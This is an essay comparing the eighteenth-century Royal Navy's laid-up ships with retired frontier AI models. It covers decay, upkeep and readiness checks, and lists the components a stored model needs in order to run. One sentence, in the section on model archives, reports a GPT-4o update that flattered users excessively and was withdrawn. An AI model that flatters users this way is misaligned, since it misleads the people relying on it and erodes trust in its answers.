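# Keeping retired frontier AI models secure and runnable: what the Royal Navy's laid-up ships suggest

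## Laid-up warships and retired AI models: what is being compared

In peacetime the eighteenth-century Royal Navy kept most of its warships out of service, moored near the royal dockyards with a few caretakers aboard. The navy called these ships "in Ordinary". AI developers now do something similar with their frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They withdraw a model a year or two after release to make room for a newer one, and sometimes keep its files. In both cases an organisation stops using something expensive and complicated but keeps it, and may one day need it to work. Many of the navy's ships rotted while they waited. A model's files do not rot, but they are only part of what it needs to run, so a stored model may also stop working.

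### The Ordinary

The name "in ordinary" came from the navy's budget, which had three estimates. The Ordinary Estimate covered routine costs such as the dockyards and the upkeep of ships in harbour. The Sea Service Estimate covered ships at sea and their crews, and the estimate for Extraordinary Repair covered major rebuilding. A ship that left active service moved from the Sea Service Estimate to the Ordinary Estimate and stayed there until the navy sent her back to sea or broke her up.

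The budget heads never divided spending neatly. *Prices and Wages in England* describes an older scheme with only two heads, in which "Extraordinary" covered both shipbuilding and all costs at sea. By 1811 the Ordinary also included half-pay for unemployed officers and many pensions. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Yorke, the minister who presented that year's estimates to the Commons, put the whole Ordinary at £1,578,413 and the charge for ships in ordinary at £44,672. The smaller figure included dock works and new cranes but not repairs to the ships, which were funded by other votes.

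The navy laid up so many ships because crews were expensive. For 1793 Parliament granted £1,300,000 to pay and maintain 25,000 seamen and marines, or £52 a man. The largest warships, which carried 100 guns, had 850 men at full complement and 650 in peacetime, according to *First Rates of 100 guns and above*, so at that rate manning one cost about £34,000 a year even in peace. The 1818 vote, again in Hansard, allowed £2 7s. a month per man for wages, £2 for food and £2 3s. for wear and tear on the ship. A ship in Ordinary avoided nearly all of these costs. Rules of 1805, which RootsWeb's *1805* page reproduces, allowed a ship of 100 guns or more 36 seamen besides her officers and their servants, and a sloop only six.

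As a result, most of the fleet stayed in harbour. Haas (1970) wrote in *The Royal Dockyards* that in peacetime the ships in Ordinary outnumbered those in service several times over, while the whole fleet grew from 170 ships of twenty or more guns in 1739 to 360 in 1787. In January 1793, just before war with France, one of the five 100-gun ships was in commission. The other four, including Nelson's later flagship *Victory*, were in Ordinary. Some ships waited decades for active service. The *Royal William* was launched in 1719 and first saw active service in 1757.

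Laying up a ship meant partly dismantling her. According to the historian Maier, the Navy Board, in theory under the Admiralty's authority, ran the dockyards and handled the disarming and storing of ships in peacetime. Dockyard workers typically removed the sails, spars and rigging and covered the decks with canvas. They also took the stores ashore. In *In-letters and orders received by the Navy Board*, Herbert, Thompson and colleagues ordered this in 1701 for thirteen ships at Chatham and Portsmouth, to take effect as soon as the crews were paid. The yards set some equipment aside for particular ships. In the same collection, Cooper, a dockyard officer, listed 54 ships in February 1699 that were to have their rigging, stores and furniture "fitted and laid apart for them". At least some ships kept their masts, since a 1699 order from Russell, Rooke and colleagues for preserving ships in Ordinary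 included coating the masts with tar, rosin and tallow.

A laid-up ship was left with her hull and a few people. Falconer's *Dictionary of the Marine* (corrected edition, 1780) applies the word "ordinary" first to the people and then to the ships. It lists the gunner, boatswain, carpenter, deputy purser and cook, with their servants. These standing officers remained attached to a ship while she was out of service. A separate gang of labourers went from ship to ship to pump, moor, move and clean them.

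Guardships were kept in a state between the Ordinary and service at sea, and the navy knew it was paying for two different levels of readiness. In April 1699 Cornwallis, Rooke and colleagues ordered the guardships at Chatham, Portsmouth and Plymouth to keep their rigging and guns so as to be readier for sea, and directed the Navy Board to regard them as no longer in Ordinary. Eighteenth-century guardships kept at least a quarter of their normal crew.

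### What a retired model consists of

A large trained AI model is stored as a set of very large files. The most important hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Running the model also requires a serving stack, which consists of specialised processors and the software that loads the weights onto them, feeds in the user's text and returns the output. Most customers don't handle the weights or the serving stack themselves. They send requests over the internet to a named model, and the developer decides which weights and serving stack are used for that name.

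A model can therefore leave service by degrees.

| State | What still runs | Who can use the model | Nearest naval state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | The serving stack, at full capacity | Any customer | In commission |
| Deprecated | The same, until an announced retirement date | Any customer, for now | In commission, with orders to pay off |
| Restricted access | A smaller serving stack | People the developer selects | No close match |
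| Warm standby | A maintained stack, with the model loaded or loadable at short notice | Nobody, until a need arises | Guardship |
| Cold storage | Nothing; the files sit on disk or tape | Nobody | In Ordinary |
| Deletion | Nothing, and the weights are gone | Nobody, ever | Broken up |

The match in the fifth row is loose because a ship in Ordinary had a carpenter living aboard, while a file in cold storage may have no one assigned to it. The word "retired" also covers more than one row. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a retired model on its *Model deprecations* page as one that is no longer available for use, so requests to it fail. Customers can't tell from this whether the model could be running again in an hour or in six months.

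### How quickly models retire

Anthropic's schedule, as of early December 2026, shows how short a model's working life has become. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, about 13 months after release, with two months' warning. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Two models from early 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, had lasted 22 and 25 months. Anthropic retired eight models during 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. In total, the schedule lists twenty retired versions, the equivalent of laid-up ships, and eighteen still in service.

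The company sets the earliest retirement date for its newest models at about a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, will retire no sooner than 9 November 2027. Models can stay in service after that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has done since passing its own in October 2026.

These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's Claude service have their own. The same model can therefore be retired for one customer and still in service for another, a complication the navy did not have with a ship.

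Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. The navy laid up ships for a similar reason. Laying up a ship freed its sailors for the active fleet, much as retiring a model frees processors for the models still in service.

### Why anyone would want an old model back

The first reason to keep a retired model runnable is to have a fallback. Companies build software around a particular model, and that software can break when the model is withdrawn. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change was 39 days late. The 82% figure overstates the damage somewhat, because two reviewers who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to live systems and 45%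 as planned work with no breakage mentioned. Warning time also seems to matter a good deal. Of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Longer notice could therefore meet much of this need without reviving any models. It would not help a developer who finds a serious fault in a new model after its predecessor has gone, which is the closest parallel here to a naval emergency.

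Researchers also need old models to check published results. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model was already retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Most of that 42% is a forecast from announced retirement dates, since only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication.

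Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 20,575 language-processing papers that used a closed model, meaning one whose weights only the developer holds, from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the developers had deprecated at least one version used in 71.6% of the papers and shut down at least one used in 34.3%. For 1,348 papers, every closed model used was no longer available. Storing retired models would not fully solve this, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Even if a developer restored every model it had served, readers would often have to guess which one a paper had used.

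A model can also disappear from a service without being lost. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ran tests through a single commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked again on 17 August, the host no longer offered ten of the fifteen models named in the study. But these were mostly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so other people may well have copies they could run. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a closed model.

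A working name does not guarantee that the model is unchanged, either. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models act as a venture capital fund in September 2025 and measured how far they favoured some founders over others. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities was only about four fifths as strong. Anyone who wants to confirm that a revived model is the old one will need reference outputs, which are answers recorded while the model was in service.

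Anthropic gives two further reasons on its schedule page. Some users value a specific model and do not want its successor. The company also writes that retirement brings risks to "model welfare", meaning any interests the model itself may have. Whether it has any is an open question. The two concerns call for different amounts of upkeep. Users attached to an old model need to be able to run it, but someone worried about the model's welfare might accept cold storage, at least for a while, because, unlike deletion, it can be undone.

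### The first difference, and three predictions

The navy kept ships in Ordinary so that it could mobilise them for a war or the threat of one. When a member asked in 1811 whether Britain needed so many ships, Yorke answered that the country had to be ready to face its enemy in all parts of the globe. He added that the navy was breaking up vessels beyond repair, since keeping those in Ordinary was "the worst policy", so in principle every ship there could return to service.

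Retired models are not kept for any such purpose. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights and "hopes" to make past models publicly available again, but it has given no date. The OpenAI and Google policies, as Kim summarises them, cover how much warning customers get, not whether models will return. No developer is known to have promised to have a retired model running again within a stated time. The lack of such a promise weakens the comparison and also removes a test of whether stored models still work. War exposed the navy's failures because the Admiralty ordered ships to sea and some could not go. Without a similar test, a stored model can be unusable for years before anybody finds out.

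If the comparison holds in spite of this, the naval record suggests three things to expect of stored models.

1. Idle things decay. Ships rotted at their moorings. A model's files can suffer damage too, although a fixity check, which recomputes a file's digital fingerprint and compares it with the original, will reveal it. Software drift looks like the likelier trouble: unchanged serving software stops working, or stops being safe, because the things around it have changed. A model that loaded and answered correctly after years without attention would count against this prediction.

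2. Caretakers lose competence. A review in the 1740s found at least half of the warrant officers on laid-up ships too old or too sickly to serve anywhere else. The engineers who know a retired model are more likely to move to a newer one or leave the company, with much the same effect on the model. If strangers could restart it from written instructions alone, the loss would matter little.

3. Readiness on paper is false. In 1755 the Admiralty found ships at Plymouth that the yard had not touched for ten years, though they had been part of the fleet all that time. A developer can likewise state truthfully that it has kept a model's weights when nobody has tried to load them. Only a trial restart would settle the matter.

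## How laid-up ships decayed, and what stopped it

Fungus did most of the damage to ships in Ordinary. Shipwrights called it dry rot because it reduced timber to dust, but it grows only in wood that is damp and exposed to air. Ramsbottom (1937), in *Dry Rot in Ships*, pointed out that wood stays sound if it is always dry or always under water. His example was the piles of the London Bridge of 1176, some of which came out of the ground in good condition in 1937. A moored warship's bottom was under water, but rain soaked the timbers above it and closed hatches kept the air around them still.

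### How the rot took hold

The trouble often began with the timber. Freshly cut oak is full of sap and takes years to dry out, or season. In wartime the yards could not wait and built ships from green wood. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s article *Dry-Rot* (1823) describes what happened to such wood inside a closed hull. The stages were roughly these:

1. Water entered the timber. Rain came through the decks and seams, and it had often soaked the lower hull before launch, because a ship built in the open collected water like a tank. Oak consists of long tubes, so a log with one wet end drew moisture along its whole length.
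2. The damp stayed in. With hatches and gunports shut, the air in the hold hardly moved. The canvas that yards spread over the decks of laid-up ships kept the rain off but may have made this worse.
3. Spores, which drift about in the air, settled on the wood and germinated. Warmth helped them. Fine threads spread over the surface and thickened into a skin like leather.
4. The threads grew through the timber and carried moisture into neighbouring wood that had been dry. The damage was worst where two pieces met imperfectly, such as at the ends of beams and the joints between planks.
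5. The inside went first. A timber could keep a thin, sound-looking shell after its core had turned to powder.

According to *Dry-Rot*, souring sap caused the decay and the fungus fed on the result. Ramsbottom, who studied fungi, thought the fungus itself caused the decay. The disagreement mattered little in a dockyard, because both explanations led to the same advice to dry the timber before using it and keep air moving around it afterwards.

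An inspector who walked the decks could entirely miss rot in the hidden core. Maier describes yards finding severe decay only when they prepared ships for war, or after the ships had sailed.

Warships in service rotted too, and *Dry-Rot* attributes some of this to the heat of a large crew in stuffy, damp air. During the war with Napoleon, Admiral Collingwood discovered that his flagship *Venerable* had spent six months at sea with "only a copper sheet between us and eternity". Cargo also affected decay. The merchant ship *Brothers*, built of green timber at Whitby, carried one load of hemp, which gave off warm moisture, and within a year only a thin outer skin of her planking was sound. Ships in the coal and lime trades could last a century because air moved freely through their holds and the cargo absorbed the damp.

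Ships in Ordinary rotted because laying them up tended to leave them damp, closed and unvisited, not simply because they were idle. A ship had a better chance if she went in dry and somebody aired her. How well a stored model keeps similarly depends on the condition in which the developer puts it away and on what changes around it afterwards, and the number of years in storage is only a rough guide to either.

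### The remedies and how well they worked

The Admiralty had rules for upkeep well before its worst failures. The 1699 order from Russell, Rooke and colleagues required all the yards to scrape the hulls of ships in Ordinary as well as coat the masts. In May 1701 Herbert, Mitchell and Churchill told the Navy Board to dock laid-up sheathed ships from time to time, search their bottoms carefully and put them in the condition needed for service in the West Indies. Sheathing was an extra outer layer that protected a hull from shipworm, a burrowing clam that thrives in warm seas.

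Both orders dealt mainly with the outside of the ship. Tar slowed ordinary rot in seasoned wood by keeping the weather out, since this rot works inwards from a surface that is repeatedly wetted and dried. But tar could not stop dry rot, and green timber coated with tar or paint decayed inside while its surface looked perfect.

Ventilation came closer to addressing the cause. In 1665 a man named Murray proposed running metal pipes from the galley fire to the hold. Sutton recommended a similar system in 1748, and the navy put it in all new ships until 1757. Wind-sails, canvas funnels that sent a breeze below deck, then replaced it. From 1783 the navy also put four of Brodie's airing stoves in each ship of the line, the type of large warship that fought in fleet battles. It is unclear how much any of this helped a ship in Ordinary. The pipes relied on a galley fire, which suited a ship with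 a crew to feed, and wind-sails needed someone to set them and take them in when it rained.

A few trials included a comparison. Many people believed that oak lasted longer if it was felled in winter, when they supposed the sap had drained out. To test this, the navy built the sloop *Hawke* with winter-felled timber on one side and timber felled at the usual time on the other. When the yard took the sloop apart in 1803, both sides were equally rotten.

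The navy also tried sinking ships to stop the fungus, after officers noticed that a frigate which had sunk at Malta was free of it when she was raised. In 1816 it sank *Eden* in Plymouth Sound and left her sister ship *Mersey* afloat; both were infected. According to *Dry-Rot*, *Eden* came up after about eighteen months without a trace of fungus, while *Mersey* was almost covered in it. *Eden* was still sound a year later and went out to the East Indies. According to another account, she was under water for only five months, and a year afterwards the yard found a good deal of fungus inside her, though none of it was growing. In both accounts sinking seems to have halted the rot, but the trial compared only two ships. Sinking could not restore wood that had already rotted. When a diving bell went down to *Royal George*, decades after she sank at her moorings, her oak sides were a heap of broken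 timber and mud.

Other treatments did harm. American shipbuilders packed salt into the joints of their hulls. On one salted ship, *Florida*, which the British captured, everything became wet in damp weather, the ironwork rusted and the crew's health suffered. At Woolwich an inventor named Lukin tried to dry timber and fill it with resinous vapour in a large kiln. The kiln exploded and killed eight men.

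The best-supported remedy was to build with dry timber and keep it dry. For a long time the yards had left the bare frames of new ships in the open for two to four years, believing that this seasoned them. Thomas Wade, who ran experiments on timber in the dockyards, observed that rain collected in the bottom of such a ship and that moss grew there. The navy eventually put roofs over its building slips and left the sides open to the air, as the Swedes and Venetians had done before. In 1816 *Wellington* became the first ship of the line launched from under a permanent roof in England. *Dry-Rot* recommends only one safe cure for wood that has already rotted, which is to cut it out quickly.

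### A new ship that rotted and an old one that lasted

The case of *Queen Charlotte*, a warship of the largest class (a first-rate), shows how little decay depended on age. Before Deptford dockyard launched her in 1810, workers tried to dry her by covering the hatches and heating the inside to about 120 degrees. After the launch she went to Plymouth, where men caulking her topsides found the planks decaying fast. *Dry Rot in Ships* recounts that she was then fourteen months old and had never been in commission. She needed new planking inside and out from the topsides to the gun deck, as well as many new beams and timbers. By 1816 the repairs had cost £94,499, more than the £88,534 the navy had paid to build her.

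Many people blamed the Canadian oak and American pitch pine in her hull, but *Dry-Rot* puts more of the blame on the heating. Stoves and tubes drove hot air into the spaces between her timbers, so that "every part of the ship was converted into a hot-house". The two accounts disagree about whether this happened before the launch or after the first signs of rot. Either way, the people who heated her understood that damp was harmful but missed the importance of fresh air.

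In 1812 the Navy Board consulted James Sowerby, a naturalist who knew fungi, about a rotting ship. *Dry Rot in Ships* reproduces his advice, which was to clear everything that blocked the flow of air through the ship and to stretch an awning over the whole of her. He later claimed to have saved her. The board paid him 200 guineas but did not credit him with saving her, because the Plymouth yard had already removed all the defective wood. The board's objection was fair, because a ship's recovery is weak evidence for either remedy when the yard airs her and cuts out the rot in the same refit.

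Reports of the rot should be read with the same caution. According to Hansard, a petitioner named Burridge told the Commons in 1824 that nearly half the navy's vessels had dry rot to some degree, and that a recent survey had found several, including *Queen Charlotte*, "entirely destroyed". But *Queen Charlotte* survived until 1892 and spent her later years as the navy's gunnery school. Burridge's figure of one half is weak evidence because he blamed dry rot on felling oaks to suit the tanners, who wanted the bark, and he was promoting a substitute for the bark.

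*Royal William* waited 38 years for active service, yet *Dry Rot in Ships* reports that she helped relieve Gibraltar when she was over sixty and flew the port admiral's flag at Spithead in 1805. The navy had rebuilt her half a dozen times, according to *Dry-Rot*. When the yard broke her up, the only original timber left was in the lowest part of the hull, where seawater outside and bilge water inside had always kept it wet. That wood had turned black and was perfectly sound.

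It is unclear how much of the rebuilding took place before 1757, so she is weak evidence of how well a ship could survive in Ordinary on light upkeep. She is better evidence that a navy willing to keep replacing parts could keep a ship going almost indefinitely. A model that a developer keeps runnable for decades may come to resemble her, with the original weights running on entirely newer software.

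### The thirty ships of 1677

Laid-up ships kept rotting even though the Admiralty was issuing sensible orders by 1699. The navy may not have known enough, it may have lacked the money, or the yards may not have done the work. People were already arguing over these explanations in the 1680s, in the case of thirty ships that Parliament had agreed to fund in 1677 to catch up with France.

The royal yards were to build twenty-three of the ships and private builders the other seven. According to Le Fevre, in *We have … great work which the Nations Eyes is upon*, each needed at least two thousand oaks. Money was short from the start, and merchants who had waited more than six months for payment refused to supply more timber on credit. Charles II had also made the ships larger than Parliament had approved, and the money ran out with six unbuilt.

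Samuel Pepys, the diarist, had argued for the ships in Parliament while he was Secretary of the Admiralty. He lost that post in 1679 and returned in 1684 to find most of the thirty decaying, though most had never left harbour and the first of them, *Lenox*, was only six years old. Planks had sprung from the sterns, and the wooden pegs that held the planks had rotted. Workmen had nailed boards and pitch-coated canvas over the worst places, and some of the timber behind had "perish'd to powder". The Navy Board itself had reported that several ships might sink at their moorings.

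The ships' critics blamed hasty building, green timber and planks from the Baltic. Pepys answered that the builders had taken between one and four years over twenty-three of them. Wade later observed that a hull standing in the rain soaked up water, which weakens Pepys's answer because a slower build left the hull exposed for longer. Pepys himself mentioned a ship whose builder had asked for more than £100 to repair her keel before she left the slip. He still blamed the decay entirely on the "plain Omission" of the usual precautions for preserving new ships.

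Pepys was defending his own ships against the men who had replaced him. According to a description of the modern edition of his *Memoires*, on Historic Naval Fiction's *Age of Sail Naval Non-Fiction Section*, the book's many facts and figures are misleading and far from impartial. But a report by a French naval expert supported his account of the state of the fleet. His phrase about the usual precautions also implies that the yards already knew what to do.

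Both funding and management had been poor. The commissioners who ran the Admiralty from 1679 to 1684 had almost no naval experience when they started, and they cut spending hard. In 1686 James II handed the work to a commission of experts, including the shipbuilder Anthony Deane, with £400,000 a year for the navy and three years to put it into thorough repair. They finished in two and a half years. Nobody had learned anything new about rot in the meantime, so the recovery was probably due to funding and competent shipbuilders. The commission's warmest admirer was again Pepys, who had largely devised it.

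### Orders the yards ignored

The same thing happened two generations later. When peace came in 1748, the yards began discharging workmen by the thousand. By the autumn of 1750, according to *The Royal Dockyards*, they had too few shipwrights and caulkers, the trades that kept laid-up hulls sound.

In 1749 John Montagu, Earl of Sandwich, then at the Admiralty, toured all the dockyards with several colleagues. The Navy Board had rarely sent more than one or two people to inspect them. He was satisfied with Woolwich and Portsmouth. Elsewhere he found idle workmen, badly stored timber, and families living and cooking in the great cabins of laid-up ships, against standing orders. He sent the Navy Board a series of instructions, but by 1751, Maier writes, it had carried out very few and ignored many outright. Nobody ever reported whether the yards had corrected the abuses he found.

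The Navy Board could do this because the Admiralty appointed its members but could not normally dismiss them. Inside each yard, the resident commissioner could advise the master shipwright but not give him orders. The Navy Board sat in London and depended on the dockyard officers to tell it what was happening. Maier adds that the records often listed ships in Ordinary as being in good condition when they were barely seaworthy.

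The navy's records showed ships as ready when they were not, because the officers who supplied the information were also responsible for the ships. The comparison predicts the same problem for stored models. A developer that relies on its storage team to report that a model still works would have the same weakness.

George Anson, who became First Lord of the Admiralty in 1751, tried to increase the number of ships that could go to sea at any time, but the Navy Board resisted most of his reforms as interference. A review in 1755 identified Plymouth as the worst of the yards. Nobody had touched some of the ships there since 1745. The previous war lasted until 1748, so a lack of peacetime money can't fully explain the neglect.

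This time the Admiralty dismissed Plymouth's Master Attendant and its Clerk of the Survey. It also persuaded the Privy Council to remove Joseph Allin, the Surveyor of the Navy, on the grounds that he was "disordered in his senses". Allin had become joint Surveyor in 1746 alongside Jacob Acworth, who had held the office since 1715 and opposed nearly every change. Plymouth gained a new dock and slip. Dockworkers and ships' crews worked longer hours, and the Admiralty moved the building of new ships to private yards.

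The navy had 97 ships in commission or able to sail in 1753, and more than 200 by the end of 1755. Britain was preparing for war with France, and would have been taking ships out of Ordinary and finding crews for them whatever state the yards were in, so the increase is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The yards' few docks could take only a small number of ships at a time, so they can hardly have rebuilt a hundred rotten hulls in two years. Many of the additional ships had probably needed only stores, rigging and minor work.

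### Green timber and the reforms of Sandwich and Middleton

The navy won the Seven Years' War (1756-1763) with a fleet built in a hurry, much of it from unseasoned timber. *The Growing Professionalism of the Naval Shore Establishment, 1778-1811* (Cheetham, 2017) describes that fleet rotting in the dockyards while successive governments spent too little on it. Edward Hawke, First Lord in the later 1760s, ordered the Navy Board to inspect the yards, but the Board ignored him.

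The consequences became clear in 1770, when Spain drove the British out of the Falkland Islands and the navy mobilised. A Treasury secretary wrote that the Admiralty had "most miserably bungled the business". Sailors were hard to find, and Maier judged the state of the ships to be worse still. Spain settled without a war in January 1771, and Sandwich then returned to the Admiralty as First Lord. When he visited the laid-up ships at Chatham that year, workmen had to dig out masses of fungus before anyone could see the timbers. He believed that if war had come, the navy would have had to build again in haste, and that few of the new ships would have lasted more than six years.

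Sandwich resumed annual inspections, now taking members of the Navy Board with him. From 1773 the inspectors also checked the stores of ships in Ordinary with each ship's boatswain and carpenter present. Sandwich cancelled contracts for some new ships, sent some frigates to private yards for repair, and set out to build up three years' supply of seasoned timber.

The timber plan meant putting off repairs, because wood had to be left unused while it seasoned. Ships that waited for repair decayed further and then needed more wood. Sandwich responded by buying more timber. He paid higher freight charges to bring it from farther away, and he secured a legal limit on the size of the East India Company's ships, which also needed the largest trees. By the middle of 1773 the yards held about three years' supply.

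Wood bought after 1771 can hardly have been fully dry by then, and much of it was Baltic oak, which got a bad reputation. The yards repaired *Mars* with oak from Stettin for £26,000, about the price of a new ship, and she was unfit for service two and a half years later. Contemporaries blamed the oak, but new planks fastened to infected frames might have rotted wherever the wood came from.

Money that Parliament voted for repairs was not always spent on the ships it was meant for. Between 1774 and 1783 Parliament approved 52 requests to repair 74-gun ships. The yards repaired 39 of those ships and spent the rest of the money on eleven others. They may have had good reasons, since a yard often learned how bad a hull was only after opening it up. But anyone using the votes to tell which ships were sound would have been wrong about some of them.

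Sir Charles Middleton became Comptroller of the Navy, the leading member of the Navy Board, in 1778. This let him change how the board worked from within, which Sandwich and Anson had tried to do from outside. Cheetham credits the board's growing professionalism with making it possible to cover the bottoms of the battle fleet's ships with thin copper plates. The copper kept out shipworm but did not stop rot inside the hull, as Collingwood later found.

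The repairs that followed the American war mattered more for laid-up ships. According to *Contemporary concerns*, a history of the navy in this period, the British fleet was in good condition by 1790, after a decade spent repairing ships and finishing new ones. Britain had 276 warships, potentially including 130 ships of the line, while France had 73 ships of the line and Spain had 72.

### The mobilisation record

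Mobilisation tested all this work. The table has gaps where there is no reliable figure. Its last row covers refitting during a war.

| Mobilisation | Ships reported fit | Ships got to sea | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1739, war with Spain | – | – | – |
| 1755, approaching war with France | Over 200 in commission or able to sail by the end of the year; 97 in 1753 | – | Up to two years |
| 1770, Falklands crisis | No count; many in poor repair (Maier) | – | No figure; "incredibly slow" (Maier) |
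| 1778, France joins the American war | No count; fleet in bad repair (Cheetham) | – | About three months available before France entered |
| 1787, Dutch crisis | – | – | – |
| 1790, Nootka Sound crisis | Potentially 130 ships of the line | "The greater part" of the fleet | Ordered in early May; no completion date |
| 1793, war with France | – | – | – |
| 1804–05, refitting before Trafalgar | – | 39 fitted for sea | 17 months |

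Even the filled cells do not measure quite the same thing. The figure for 1755 combines ships already at sea with ships that could have gone. The three months in 1778 were the time the navy had rather than the time it needed, partly because Lord North's government had put off preparing the fleet for fear of provoking France into joining the war. Ships therefore went without repair orders even though the yards had seasoned timber.

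The need for crews complicates every row of the table. Most sailors left the navy in peacetime, and in 1749 Parliament's hostility forced the Admiralty to withdraw a plan to pay 20,000 of them a retainer. Even a sound ship could not sail without a crew, so a slow mobilisation does not by itself prove bad upkeep.

The most useful comparison is between the mobilisations of 1770 and 1790. Both crises were disputes with Spain over distant territory that came seven years after a major war and ended without fighting. In 1770 the mobilisation was disorganised and the ships were in poor condition. According to More than Nelson's *The Spanish Armament*, the 1790 order went out in early May, and press gangs began taking the crews of merchant ships in the Thames. More than Nelson's *1790 Overview* (2018) states that most of the fleet was mobilised under Lord Howe before Spain gave way.

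The yards understood dry rot hardly better in 1790 than in 1770, and the disastrous heating of *Queen Charlotte* was still twenty years away. But they had spent the 1780s repairing ships, and the Navy Board no longer resisted the work. Together with the recovery of 1686, the crises of 1770 and 1790 make a fair case that the main failures were in funding and execution, though two crises are too few to prove it and the fleets differed in other ways. Better knowledge would have saved some ships but done little for the neglected ones at Plymouth.

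Even without good upkeep, quick repairs could get ships to sea. When Lord Melville took over the Admiralty in 1804, a year into the renewed war with France, many ships were worn out from blockading French ports. He turned to Middleton, soon to become Lord Barham, who recommended fitting new planks and bracing the weakened hulls with diagonal timbers, which was much faster than rebuilding them. The yards used Polish fir to save their best oak. They fitted 39 ships for sea before Trafalgar, equal to about a third of the navy's strength. Melville accepted that the repairs would not last as long as he would have liked in quieter times.

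## Storing the weights and everything else the model needs

A yard that laid up a ship had to look after the hull and keep her rigging, sails and stores, some of which it set aside for her by name. A developer storing a model has a similar job. The weights correspond to the hull, the largest and most expensive part, but on their own they are just a long list of numbers. The developer also needs the parts that turn a user's text into numbers, run the calculation and turn the result back into text.

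### The parts of a working model

A language model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. The tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens and gives each a number. The architecture code combines those numbers with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, which produce a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Instructions, filters and connections to other programs also affect what the user sees.

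| Part | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Nothing can replace them; a second training run would produce a different model |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | The model receives the wrong numbers and returns gibberish |
| Architecture code | Sets the form and order of the calculations | The software can't load the weights, or combines them wrongly |
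| Numerical format | Fixes how many bits each weight has and how to scale it | The software misreads the weights; a coarser format changes some answers |
| Chat template | Marks where instructions, the user's text and the model's replies begin | The model may ramble, ignore instructions or write the user's side as well |
| System prompts | Give standing instructions on tone, rules and tools | The model's manner and behaviour shift |
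| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks among likely tokens | Answers become more erratic or more repetitive |
| Safety filters | Screen requests and answers, often with a separate model | Users get answers that the original service would have blocked |
| Tool interfaces | Let the model search, run code or open files | The model calls tools that aren't there, and tasks fail halfway |
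| Reference outputs | Record answers from the model's time in service | Nobody can show that the restored model matches the old one |

Some of these failures are obvious within a minute, such as gibberish from the wrong tokenizer. Others are easy to miss, because a model with a slightly wrong template or a missing system prompt can still write fluent answers that differ only a little from the old ones. The best way to catch this is to compare the model's answers with saved reference outputs. Good records also make other losses easier to repair. If the code is lost, an engineer with a full description of the architecture could rewrite it and test the new version against the old answers.

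The smaller parts are easy to lose because they are rarely kept in one place. *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes companies whose prompt history is spread across three code repositories, two configuration systems and a chat thread. The blog post is about businesses that build on models, and frontier developers may keep better records.

Parts that a model needs can also disappear on a different schedule from the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down its older text-moderation filters in October 2025. In February 2026 it dropped a tool for running commands on a user's computer, along with the only model that could use it. It scheduled its store of reusable prompts and its Evals platform, where customers tested models, to close on 30 November 2026. Anyone who had kept prompts or test results only there needed to copy them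 out before that date.

An archive also has to record exactly which model it holds. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the name covers several dated versions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that voice and image generation in ChatGPT used models similar to, but distinct from, the text version. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it days later. From that September, some users who had chosen GPT-4o found that ChatGPT was passing their emotional conversations to a different, safety-focused model, according to 量子位 (QbitAI) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article on the campaign to save GPT-4o. Even perfectly restored GPT-4o weights would not reproduce what those users saw, because some of the replies came from the other model.

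### Customers' fine-tuned versions

Many businesses pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The result may be a complete new set of weights, or a small file of changes that works only with the exact original weights. OpenAI's customers use their fine-tuned versions through its service and never have the files themselves.

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down a group of older models, including GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o. The shutdown, announced on 22 April, also covered fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI recommended a newer model to replace each one, but customers who wanted the same customisation had to fine-tune the newer model themselves. The fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 stayed available for 25 days after the original models closed on 28 September.

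Customers had some reason to be confused. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found an old sentence on the same page, about shutdowns announced in 2023, stating that fine-tuned models "are not affected". In a newer sentence, OpenAI promised that fine-tuned versions would work until it "deprecated" the underlying model. OpenAI defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the shutdown, but the fine-tuned versions were still running months later. OpenAI's November 2026 wording is clearer and ties fine-tuned versions to the shutdown dates of their base models.

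In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Anyone who kept the training examples can repeat the fine-tuning, but will soon have to do it somewhere other than OpenAI. The company stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1 mini.

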